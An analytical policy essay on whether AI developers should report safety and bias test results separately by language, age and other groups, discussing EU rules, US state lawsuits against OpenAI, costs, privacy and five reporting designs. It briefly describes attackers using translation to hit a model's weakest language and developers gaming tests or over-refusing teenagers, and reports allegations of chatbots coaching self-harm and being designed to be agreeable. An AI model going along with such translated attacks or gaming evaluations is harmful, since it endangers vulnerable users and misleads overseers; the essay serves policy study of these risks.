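Suppose a developer tests a model's safeguards in ten languages, with equal numbers of prompts in each. The model gives a harmful answer to 10% of the prompts in one language and to none in the other nine, so the average is 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would need about 230 attempts for a 90% chance of getting a harmful answer. In the weakest language, where the chance is 10% per attempt, the attacker would need only 22.

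Tests have found such differences, with models calling software tools for harmful requests far more often in Igbo than in English. Attackers can use translation software to exploit a model's weakest language without speaking it, so poor safeguards in Igbo can endanger people who have never heard of the language. The claim that catastrophic harm reaches everyone therefore supports requiring results by language.

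The EU code may already indirectly require tests in languages other than English. Providers must test a model with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it have, and must check whether its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Many attackers can use translation software, so testing only in English would be hard to justify. But the code doesn't mention languages in these requirements, and a provider could test in many languages and still report a single combined rate.

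### Manipulation depends on the person

Of the four specified risks, harmful manipulation is the least suited to a single figure, because what persuades one person may not persuade another. The code's description of this risk includes personalised targeting and "exploitation based on protected characteristics", such as age or disability.

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people to discuss their savings with a model instructed to promote a bad investment. The model persuades 30 of them, or 3%. If 15 of those 30 are among the 50 participants aged over 75, the rate is 30% for that group and about 1.6% for everyone else. The margin of error for the older group would be about ±13 percentage points, but the gap would still be obvious. A developer that reported only the 3% could conclude that the model was poor at manipulation, even though it would be much more effective for a fraudster who targeted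 older people.

Providers have to assess manipulation of "large populations", and this wording could lead them to look only at the average effect. But in an election or a fraud, it can be enough to influence the few per cent of people who are most susceptible. A test that reports the most susceptible groups separately would therefore measure the danger better, even for a regulator interested only in harm to society as a whole.

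Manipulation is the specified risk for which group results are most useful. It is also one of the most expensive to test by group, because the test needs enough real people from each group.

### Harm to minors and the states' lawsuits

Harm to young chatbot users is the clearest example of what a list of catastrophic dangers can leave out. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight states allege that ChatGPT coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others. They also allege that OpenAI designed it to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that it has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence.

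OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" but that no system was perfect. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August. The courts have not decided whether the allegations are true.

None of this fits easily into the EU code's four specified risks. The code gives public mental health as an example of a risk that providers should consider, but they can decide that it isn't systemic. The frameworks' thresholds for weapons and hacking don't cover it either, so a model could stay below every threshold for catastrophic danger and still be unsafe for a 14-year-old in distress.

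Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection law, which makes the contents of safety reports more important. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks. They want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages.

Suppose a developer advertised that its chatbot answered 99% of sensitive questions safely, but its own tests showed 90% for teenagers. The statement would be accurate for all users, but a state could argue in court that it misled parents. Publishing the teenagers' figure would weaken that argument, but it would also give the state evidence that the developer knew about the problem. As in the Workday case, the threat of a lawsuit could lead a developer to fix the problem, disclose it or avoid creating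 a record of it.

Separate scores for under-18s can also understate risk if the developer tests the model only with its protections for teenagers on, because the product may not recognise every teenager. Suppose the model gives unsafe answers to 1% of sensitive questions with the protections on and 10% with them off. If the product recognises 80% of teenagers, and all teenagers ask similar numbers of these questions, the actual rate for teenagers is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. A report with only the 1% figure would understate the rate by almost two-thirds, so it should also state how often the product fails to recognise a teenager.

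The suits also address risks beyond harm to individuals. Some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes claims about hacking as well as children. A regulator could likewise ask one developer for both a single worst-case result on whether the model can help build a weapon and separate results on self-harm for teenagers.

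## What detailed reporting costs developers

Results by group cost more to produce than a single average. The developer may need extra test cases, people to grade them and personal data it has never collected. Readers can also sometimes identify someone from the results, and the results can become evidence in a lawsuit. How much these problems matter depends on the kind of system and on who sees the results.

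### The price of testing by group

One recent estimate of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act is €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes it to the European Commission but names no document, and the AI chapter of the Commission's 2025 cost analysis doesn't contain it. According to Mills, the estimate covers only systems that already have to follow product-safety and quality-management rules. It probably wouldn't cover a CV-screening tool, and Mills expects compliance to cost more for systems not already subject to such rules. The range is weak evidence because there is no published calculation behind it.

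Better-documented estimates differ in what they cover. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal for the Digital Omnibus, estimates that documentation and providing information cost about €8,000 for one high-risk system. A 2021 study for the Commission, summarised by DataGuidance, put the total cost at about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment in it, but that total also includes work on training data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

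The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), the research institute whose study the think tank had used, replied that it had instead estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a new quality management system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. Only a company with no such system would pay all of this. An EU official told Tech Monitor that €400,000 was the maximum cost and came from an expert's estimate for companies with 100 employees, based on the medical devices sector.

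The German AI Association estimates the cost at €300,000 a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. More than €200,000 of that is for certification. The provider of a CV tool can do its own assessment, so it might avoid much of this expense.

None of these figures shows the cost of testing by group separately. The Commission lacked reliable evidence to estimate the cost of the Omnibus's new rules on sensitive data, the measure closest to such testing.

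Grading the 750 cases needed to measure a 2% failure rate to within one percentage point would take a person 37.5 hours at three minutes per answer. At €40 an hour, the Commission's approximate labour cost for information services, that would cost roughly €1,500. Doing the same in ten languages would cost €15,000, and grading the 300,000 cases in the 400-cell report described earlier would cost €600,000. If software graded everything and people checked one answer in ten, that last figure would fall to €60,000 plus the cost of the software. These estimates exclude writing and translating the prompts.

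Detailed reporting sometimes takes almost no extra work. Anthropic, for example, had already tested Claude Fable 5.1 in seven languages, so it could have published a separate rate for each language instead of a single rate.

Unclear rules add to the expense. The Commission estimates that compliance costs 34% more without harmonised standards, based on a survey with 44 responses from companies that had joined its voluntary AI Pact. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, about 13% expected 50% to 80%, and about 27% expected 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The Commission's 34% average matches the result of counting those 40% as expecting no increase. Among the companies that gave a figure, the average would be about 57%.

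When the Commission consulted small and medium-sized companies, 30% reported uncertainty about the AI Act's scope and rules, while 12% mentioned limited resources. A fixed list of groups and measures could therefore be cheaper to follow than a vague duty, even if it required more figures. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a study based on interviews with companies, found that they struggled most with overlapping EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services, rather than with the AI Act itself. A medical AI company that had to divide patients into different age bands under two laws would pay twice to produce nearly the same information.

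### Small firms and frontier developers

The same test costs a small firm a much larger share of its revenue. For a company with €1 million in revenue, grading ten languages at €15,000 would cost 1.5% of revenue, and the 400-cell report would cost 60%. *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year in early 2025. The 400-cell report would cost about 0.005% of that.

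A fair comparison counts only the work that the law adds to what a developer would do anyway. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) took this approach to evaluations, documentation and quality management for models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ calculations. Frontier developers already run large test programmes, so dividing the results by subgroup may add little work for them, but a ten-person company might have to build its first test programme.

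In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission accepted that the burden falls disproportionately on smaller companies, but the savings it expected from simplifying their paperwork were small. Each small mid-cap would save about €2,000 per system, or €2.5 million a year across 1,250 companies. That was less than 1% of the €297.2 million to €433.2 million the Commission expected the whole proposal to save.

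Nagrath, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, is more concerned about the largest companies. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably passed the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. Nagrath argues that American firms will therefore bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs. The Act also bases its maximum fines on a company's worldwide revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI.

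The largest possible fine, 7% of revenue, would be about $20 billion for Microsoft, more than its AI business earned. Mills notes that this maximum applies to banned practices and the limit for other violations is €15 million or 3% of revenue. For Microsoft, 3% would still be about $8.5 billion, so Nagrath has a point about the size of the risk. But a company can avoid a fine by complying, and the cost of calculating results by group is trivial for a company of Microsoft's size.

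### Article 4a and sensitive data

Many developers don't know the race, religion or health of the people their systems affect. EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process data on these subjects, as well as on political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. Age and sex are not on this list, so the provider of a CV tool can compare women over 50 with other applicants under the ordinary data protection rules. It needs a special legal basis to compare ethnic groups, or to compare disabled applicants with others.

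Article 4a of the amended AI Act provides one for finding and correcting bias. It replaced a narrower clause and has been in force since 27 July 2026. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the provider of a high-risk system may use sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary, and only if it meets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
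2. The provider limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the provider documents who has access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
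6. The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition affects chatbots most. A developer that can test for prejudice with invented names or prompts written in dialect has to show that these tests aren't enough before it uses data on real people's ethnicity. The evidence on simulated users suggests that such tests are sometimes inadequate.

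The fourth and fifth conditions make results harder to check. A provider can give a regulator the rejection rate for disabled applicants, but it apparently can't share the underlying records with an outside researcher. It must keep the technical file for ten years, but it may have to delete the sensitive data within months. An authority that investigates after that would have the figures but couldn't recalculate them for different groups, and the provider might have to collect the data again to test its next version.

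The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The bias they look for must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, and all six conditions still apply. The European Parliament and Council give the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias could shut some groups out of a service. An employer can now use sensitive data to check how a CV tool it has bought treats its applicants.

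This paragraph of the law expressly "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. That sentence doesn't apply to providers of high-risk systems, who must still examine their data for bias and act on what they find under Article 10. But the developer of a general chatbot may choose whether to test for bias, and may collect data on users' ethnicity for the test if it meets the conditions.

Businesses had asked the Commission to replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary", the standard in general data protection law, but lawmakers kept the stricter wording. A looser standard would give developers more freedom, but people could still refuse to state their race or religion. Most of New York's audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

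### Guessing who belongs to a group

A developer without data on race can estimate it. A common method in the United States combines a person's surname with their address, using census figures on how common each group is among people with that surname and what share of each group lives in that district. US financial regulators have used it to look for discrimination in car loans, because lenders generally may not ask those applicants for their race. The probability that someone belongs to a group is proportional to two numbers multiplied together:

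P(group | surname, district) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(district | group)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. An applicant with this surname lives in a district that is home to 0.1% of group A and 0.3% of group B. Multiplying these figures gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for group A and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for group B, so the applicant's chance of belonging to group B is 0.12 / (0.06 + 0.12), or about 67%. The method assumes that, within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live.

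Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller, because they mix the groups together. Suppose 800 suitable applicants belong to group A and 200 to group B, and the method labels 90% of group A and 70% of group B correctly:

| | True rejection rate | Rejection rate by guessed group |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 11.5% |
| Group B | 30% | 22.7% |
| Gap | 20 points | 11.2 points |

This assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the tool's decisions. If the tool's results are worst for people with distinctive surnames, whom the method labels most reliably, comparing the guessed groups can exaggerate the gap instead.

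A developer can measure the labelling errors by asking a sample of people which group they belong to, and then correct the results. In the example, about 64% of the people labelled as group B and about 8% of those labelled as group A really belong to group B. The developer can use these shares to recover the true rates of 10% and 30%, although the correction would be very noisy for small groups.

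Names and addresses also reveal little about disability or sexual orientation, and the method works badly for people who take a spouse's surname. Using it doesn't exempt developers from Article 4a, since an inferred ethnicity probably still counts as sensitive data in the EU.

### When a small cell identifies someone

A table with very small groups can reveal what happened to a particular person. Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to recommend staff for promotion and publishes these results:

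| | Staff scored | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled staff | 2 | 0 |
| Other staff | 38 | 12 |
| Everyone | 40 | 12 |

Anyone who knows the two disabled employees can now tell that the tool recommended neither of them. Removing the first row doesn't help, because readers can subtract the second row from the third. The employer would have to remove the second row as well, which leaves only the overall figure.

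This practice is called suppression, and a typical rule might hide every group with fewer than ten people. Suppression protects people in those groups from being identified, but it also leaves the smallest groups out of the report, even if the system treats them badly. The employer could instead combine several years of results until the group is large enough to report, but this delays any warning of bad treatment.

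Developers can also add random noise to each count before publishing it. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise is enough. For a given number ε, it requires that changing one person's outcome alters the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. For a single count, a developer can meet the standard by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which falls within about 3/ε of zero 95% of the time.

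If ε is 1, a published count of failures will usually be within three of the true count. In a group of 1,000 people, an error of three changes the failure rate by 0.3 percentage points, much less than the sampling error. In a group of ten, it changes the rate by 30 points.

More detailed reports need more noise to give the same overall protection. If the same people appear in separate tables by sex, by race and by both, the developer has to divide ε among the three tables. An equal split triples the noise in each table, and the rate for a group of ten could then be off by 90 percentage points.

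Privacy is a much smaller problem when the test uses no real people's data. A developer that writes 50 test prompts in Igbo can publish its chatbot's failure rate on them without revealing any Igbo speaker's personal information. Confidential reporting also reduces the problem, because a regulator can see the exact count for a group of ten patients while the public sees a rounded or combined figure.

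### Published gaps as evidence in court

A published gap gives claimants evidence they would otherwise struggle to get, but there is only indirect evidence that this discourages companies from testing. The New York employers that reportedly paid for audits but didn't post them had still measured bias, as had Workday, so their cases are better evidence that legal risk discourages publication than that it discourages testing. Nobody knows how many tests companies skipped on a lawyer's advice. Not testing can also be risky, as it is under California's employment rules.

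A legal duty to test would prevent companies from avoiding a bad result by not testing, but they could still choose groups and measures that are unlikely to reveal a gap. A safe harbour is meant to change the incentive to do this by protecting a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. Existing laws offer three models.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders keep the results of some voluntary self-tests from regulators and claimants if they act to correct any likely violation. This protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers, but not statistical analysis of existing loan files. A similar rule for AI might protect tests with invented CVs but not results for real applicants. The objection is that claimants would lose evidence. If a company found through a protected test that its CV-screening tool rejected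 half of suitable women over 50, and then fixed the tool, the women it had already rejected could not use the test results to seek compensation.

The presumption of reasonable care in Colorado's original AI Act is a different kind of safe harbour. Claimants would keep access to the evidence, but a company could qualify for the presumption with a superficial assessment unless the law specified what to test.

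The EU offers limited protection in regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Vera Lúcia Raposo explains in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that participants who act in good faith and follow the agreed plan are safe from administrative fines but remain liable for any harm they cause. Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer for such close scrutiny in return for little more than guidance. Complete immunity would attract more companies but would leave people harmed during the tests without compensation from the company.

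### What developers keep confidential

Developers also withhold detail to avoid helping attackers and to protect the tests. If a developer publishes its test questions, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well without being any safer.

Most of these risks come from the individual test items. A figure showing that a model gives harmful answers to 8% of Hindi prompts contains no dangerous instructions and doesn't reveal the test. But attackers could use it to target Hindi, so a developer might reasonably fix the problem before publishing the figure, as software companies often do with security flaws. The regulator could see the result immediately, which would stop the developer from delaying publication indefinitely.

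Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold a model's design and training data than its results by group. A rival can't rebuild a CV-screening tool from the fact that it rejects 14% of suitable women. A very detailed table could still be commercially sensitive, for example if it revealed which languages a company was preparing to sell in or how one customer's system performed. Some data may not belong to the developer, like the applicants' records on Workday's servers.

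### Critics on both sides of the 2026 changes

Some critics consider the EU's rules excessive even after the Digital Omnibus. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly move deadlines. In Raposo's view, standards that apply to healthcare, policing and education may work for one field and be nearly meaningless for another. This is a serious problem for reporting results by group. A hospital may need results for images from different scanners, while a hiring tool's users need them by sex, age and disability, so a single list of groups would suit neither. Nagrath also wants Europe to simplify its rules. Euronews (2025) quoted one group's complaint that the original proposal had failed to raise the "outdated" computing threshold for models with systemic risk.

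Consumer organisations objected to the same proposal for the opposite reason. Agustín Reyna, director general of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews in November 2025 that it amounted to deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". The final law is stricter than the proposal in at least one respect. The proposal would have ended companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, but the final law still requires companies to take measures to support that understanding.

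The Omnibus kept the clauses on results by group, so the main harm to people in those groups is the delay. Consumer organisations warned the European Commission that a delay could discourage companies from investing in compliance. The Commission accepted that it could postpone benefits for fundamental rights, but considered this proportionate because applying the rules without standards might be unworkable or extremely costly.

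Critics on both sides agree that complexity helps organisations with money. Raposo argues that uncertain rules favour companies with enough lawyers and time. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, says the people most affected by AI systems may be the least able to challenge them if oversight is too complicated. A long technical file would be hard for a ten-person company to write and for a rejected applicant to use. A short table with fixed rows would be easier for both, but it would miss any group that the regulator hadn't thought to include.

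## Which level of detail to require: the argument and the options

The case for making developers report results by group rests on five premises:

1. An average can hide a serious failure in a particular group.
2. AI systems do fail particular groups in this way.
3. The developer is well placed to find these failures.
4. Reporting a failure leads someone to correct it.
5. The benefit justifies the cost.

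The evidence from face recognition, hiring software and tests in different languages supports the first two. The other three are harder to defend for a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know who uses it or what for.

### Who can find the failures

A developer can retrain its model, run thousands of test prompts and compare one version with the next. But if another company builds the model into a homework app, the developer may know little about the children who use it. The app's maker, the deployer, may know that most of its users are 13, but if the model gives them dangerous dieting advice, the deployer usually can't retrain it. It can only change the instructions, add a filter or switch to a rival model.

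Testing the model alone may also miss the failure. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that some harms arise only when a model is combined with a particular application. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) says that even small changes to an application can make a model behave unpredictably or override its safety features. So even if a developer accurately reports that 1% of a model's answers are harmful, the rate in the homework app may be different.

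In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose dividing the work between the company that supplies the model and the company that deploys it in a product. The supplier would study how its training decisions affect different groups and disclose which companies use the model. The deployer would disclose who its users are, what they use the product for and how the product personalises its answers, and would test the product in its real setting. Data on users' race or sexuality could be shared only with auditors and government agencies, since revealing these traits can be dangerous for some people.

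Disclosing who uses which model matters because, when a product discriminates, the developer and the deployer can each blame the other. Raman and colleagues also doubt that a developer could remove all bias before selling a model. For example, a model trained never to produce racist language might be useless for finding clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a home.

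Under this division, the developer should still test by group. It can test every language it supports without knowing who its users are. A company that runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is also the deployer and can see how people use it. The developer is least well placed to find failures related to traits such as disability in products that other companies run.

Developers' staff may also overlook failures that affect people unlike themselves. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that safety tests assume a typical adult user, partly because most internal testers are adult technical professionals. For users aged 13 to 17, they propose measuring how long it takes a teenager to stop a conversation, whether the chatbot replaces human contact, how it behaves when the user is distressed and how reliably it refers a crisis to someone who can help. A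 set of single prompts can't measure most of these. Dependence on a chatbot can build over months, so only a company with data on real use, or a researcher who follows teenagers over time, could detect it.

### Whether reporting leads to correction

The companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their products, but nobody knows whether New York's hiring law reduced discrimination. Raman and colleagues likewise describe a few published audits that led companies to change or suspend a system, though publication alone did not guarantee such changes. The 16 experts interviewed for a 2024 Ada Lovelace Institute study, including people from model developers and testing companies, said that test results did not always change company practice or decisions about releasing models. The institute concluded that regulators need the power to block unsafe models.

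A report is more likely to lead to a correction if it reaches someone who can act on it. A deployer that learns its supplier's model is unsafe in Swahili can choose another model, and a regulator can order a fix. Teenagers in distress are unlikely to look up a table of error rates, so a rule that relies on users to protect themselves would do little for them.

In comments to a Californian working group in 2025, CDT warned of "transparency-washing", in which companies make token disclosures that hold nobody accountable. It argued that vague requirements for such disclosures use up political will that could have gone to a better rule.

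Whether more detail is worth its cost depends on the test and the harm. Adding a language to an automated test is much cheaper than recruiting real teenagers for a study of dependence, and a failure on self-harm matters more than a failure on film recommendations. This is a reason to require more detail for some harms than for others.

### What researchers and public bodies have proposed

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, made one of the best-known proposals. Their article in *Science* recommends that testers:

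- break results down by features that they expect to affect performance, or already know do;
- design tests that vary those features systematically, and label each item with them;
- publish the result for every item;
- publish the labels and other information about each item.

Burnell and colleagues give examples including a breast cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the overall score might replace its radiologists, whereas the detailed results suggest using the system alongside them. They also recommend choosing important features in advance and correcting for multiple comparisons, and accept that the right level of detail depends on the consequences of failure.

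The article mainly addressed researchers and relied on persuasion. Burnell later recommended that regulators and industry bodies create policies on sharing results. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author, told the Santa Fe Institute that the next step was perhaps regulatory approval like that for medical products.

ISED, the ministry that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, publishes the institute's guidance for anyone who tests a model. *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends reporting at least the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also calls for confidence intervals in almost every case, because a model that gets 87 of 100 questions right may be no better than one that gets 83.

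Under the guidance, the public would get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments could get more sensitive material, and the developer would get full details of any weakness. Testers would be expected to state which languages a test uses, but not to give a separate result for each. A tester who listed 40 languages and reported only a single average across them would therefore still be following the guidance.

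The institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies that test AI. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) tells testers to measure the components of a complex ability separately and to use enough test items for the statistical power they need. This supports separate results for different skills more clearly than for different groups of people. The document mainly covers tests of what a model can do and leaves out tests of its safeguards, which matter most for a chatbot's answers about self-harm.

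US civil rights groups have asked for much more. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations, responds to the draft that accompanied NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The letter calls for a stricter tier of testing for AI used in areas such as housing, lending, employment and health care, with results by race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, familial status and disability. The list is open-ended but doesn't name age or language, the two traits that matter most for a chatbot used by minors around the world.

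A less demanding option is to make testers state what they left out, which requires no new tests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* recommends that every set of safety tests come with a statement of which languages, legal systems and settings it does and doesn't cover. A Swahili speaker could then learn that nobody had tested a chatbot in Swahili, though not whether the chatbot was safe.

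### One chatbot, five designs

These proposals can be turned into five kinds of reporting rule. To compare them, imagine a chatbot that works in 40 languages and has both adult and under-18 users. These are the invented true rates at which it gives harmful answers to questions about self-harm:

| | Adults | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 10% | 30% |
| Each of the other 39 languages | 1% | 4% |

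In English, all the harmful answers to under-18s are responses to questions containing one slang word for self-harm that the chatbot doesn't recognise. The word appears in 5% of these users' questions, and the chatbot answers 80% of those questions harmfully, which gives the 4% rate.

The next table shows what each rule would produce if the developer used equal numbers of prompts for every language and both age groups, and the results matched the true rates.

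| Rule | What the report would contain on self-harm | Answers to grade |
|---|---|---|
| One figure per kind of harm | 2.9% harmful | 750 |
| Fixed table of groups | Adults 1.2%, under-18s 4.7%; Swahili 20%, every other language 2.5% | 30,000 |
| Worst group | Under-18s in Swahili: 30% (±3 points) | 8,750 |
| Screening, with detail for large gaps | Details for Swahili, usually for both age groups | About 11,000 |
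| Item-level results | A short public summary; every prompt and answer for the regulator | No extra answers |

### One figure per kind of harm

A single figure for each type of harm would show whether a chatbot handles self-harm worse than fraud and whether a new version is better on average, but it would not reveal if, for example, under-18s who write in Swahili get harmful answers at ten times the average rate.

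The developer could improve the figure by changing the mix of prompts. If it matched the mix to real use, with 10% of prompts from under-18s and 0.5% in Swahili, the same chatbot would score 1.4% instead of 2.9%. Both mixes are defensible, so the rule would have to specify one.

This rule leaves the developer little to do and shifts the work to deployers. The maker of the homework app and every other company with young users would each have to run their own tests to learn how the chatbot treats teenagers.

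### A fixed table of groups

A table with a row for each language and each age group would show the problem in Swahili and the higher rate for under-18s. Every developer would fill in the same rows, so deployers could compare models. A developer also couldn't quietly drop a row when the result got worse.

Separate rows for age and language would still hide the 30% rate for under-18s in Swahili. The developer would have 375 answers from that group and could calculate the rate, but wouldn't have to publish it. The table would also miss the slang word and groups without a row, such as people who write in weak English.

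A developer could train its model to do well on the groups listed in the table and neglect everyone else. It could test each language with English prompts translated so stiffly that no native speaker would write them. It could also reduce harmful answers to under-18s by refusing to discuss sensitive subjects with them at all, though a column for needless refusals would reveal this.

The developer would do most of the testing, but the regulator would have to choose the rows and keep them up to date. Templates could help. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) drafted a set for NIST, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. NIST plans to revise the draft and then submit it to a standards body, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

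### The worst group's result

Under this rule, the developer tests all 80 combinations of language and age with at least 100 prompts each and publishes the worst result with its margin of error. For this chatbot, the published result would be the one for under-18s in Swahili. A regulator could easily set a limit on that one figure. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI therapy agents. An agent would fail if its performance fell by more than a set amount in any demographic group.

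The worst group's result is partly due to chance. If the chatbot had the same 2% failure rate for all 80 groups, the worst group would typically show a failure rate of about 6% when each group is tested on 100 prompts. The developer should therefore test that group again on new prompts and publish the second result. The table above includes 750 prompts for this.

People outside the worst group learn little from a report that gives only that group's figure. A parent in Manchester would see a figure for Swahili but not the 4% rate for children who write in English.

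A minimum sample also creates a loophole, because a developer that tested only 99 prompts from a group could leave that group out. The regulator can close this loophole by ranking groups by the upper end of the confidence interval. A group with 25 safe answers out of 25 could still have a true failure rate of 11%, so it would rank as worse than a group with a well-measured rate of 3%. The developer would then have a reason to test the smaller group more.

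Merging groups is harder to prevent. If the developer combined Swahili with nine other languages, the reported rate for under-18s would fall from 30% to 6.6%. To prevent this, the regulator would have to define the groups, as it would for a fixed table.

### Screening, with detail only for large gaps

A rule could instead require a small test of every group and a larger one where the small test finds a problem. In this example, the developer would test each of the 80 groups with 100 prompts, then add 750 prompts and a written explanation for any group whose rate was at least five percentage points above the average. The small test would almost certainly pick out Swahili-speaking under-18s, and would pick out Swahili-speaking adults about 79% of the time. Under-18s in about two of the other 39 languages would also exceed the limit by chance, but the larger test would usually clear them.

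With screening, the developer would grade about 11,000 answers, instead of the 60,000 needed to test all 80 groups with 750 prompts each. This makes screening the most realistic way for a small developer to cover many groups.

However, a modest gap that affects many people would not trigger the larger test. Under-18s using languages other than Swahili get harmful answers four times as often as adults do, but their 4% rate is only about one percentage point above the average. If a million people, in the same mix as real users, each asked one question about self-harm, these under-18s would get about 3,000 more harmful answers than they would at the adults' 1% rate. The much larger gaps in Swahili would produce only about 550 extra harmful answers. A trigger based on ratios would catch the gap for under-18s, but it would also flag trivial differences in very rare harms.

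A chatbot that is equally dangerous for everyone has no gaps between groups, so it would never trigger the larger test. The rule would need a limit on the failure rate itself as well. A developer could also avoid the larger test by making its screening prompts easy, unless the regulator supplied some of them.

### Item-level results for a regulator or vetted researchers

Only this rule would be likely to uncover the slang word. The 4% failure rate for under-18s in English looks modest until someone reads the failures and sees that they all contain the same word. A researcher could then sort the prompts by that word and find the 80% failure rate.

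Item-level results can also show that a test doesn't measure what its name suggests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analysed 1,000 items from a test of basic deduction, in which a model reads statements such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and works out what a particular wolf is afraid of. The items fell into three clusters by correct answer, which suggests that scores partly reflected the models' habit of choosing certain animals. A chatbot might likewise pass a self-harm test by giving a helpline number in every reply, and a regulator could discover this only by reading the replies.

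The same paper responds to two common objections. The first is that later models may train on published test items. The paper suggests holding some items back, checking who gets access or delaying publication. The second is the burden on developers, but they have already generated the models' answers, so the extra work is mainly converting, checking and uploading them. The paper's own archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million answers to over 160,000 items in one format.

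These results still leave out anything the developer didn't test, and a developer could remove awkward prompts before the official run. A regulator could prevent this by keeping a set of secret prompts, as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests. The regulator would also need enough staff to analyse what it receives. The EU code's minimum of five random samples per test avoids this burden but would probably miss a group as small as Swahili-speaking teenagers.

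The public would depend on the summary, so the law would have to specify its contents. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar split. Companies would have to tell approved government bodies what a model can do before and after safeguards are added, and public reports would have to meet minimum standards. For a chatbot, comparing the before and after results in each language could show whether the safeguards work in English but fail in Swahili.

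### Combining the rules

A regulator could use different designs for different duties. It could use screening to decide how much the developer must measure, collect item-level records itself, publish a short table by age and language, and set a limit for the worst group. The maker of the homework app would supply information the developer lacks, such as the ages of the app's users and the kinds of questions they ask. Each design would cover some of the others' gaps, though a regulator might reasonably require only screening from a small company.

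The regulator would also have to decide how often to require reports. CDT notes that developers often release many small updates that can together change a model considerably, even if no single update seems to justify a new report. It suggests requiring reports at regular intervals as well as at major releases. An automated test in 40 languages is easier to repeat than a study with real teenagers, so the regulator could require it more often.

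### Setting outcomes and leaving the detail to developers

The opposing view is that the law should specify how safe a product must be and let developers decide how to test and report. A rule might allow harmful answers to no more than 2% of questions about self-harm in any language or age group. Such a rule would address the harm directly, and developers could adopt better tests without waiting for a regulator to revise a table.

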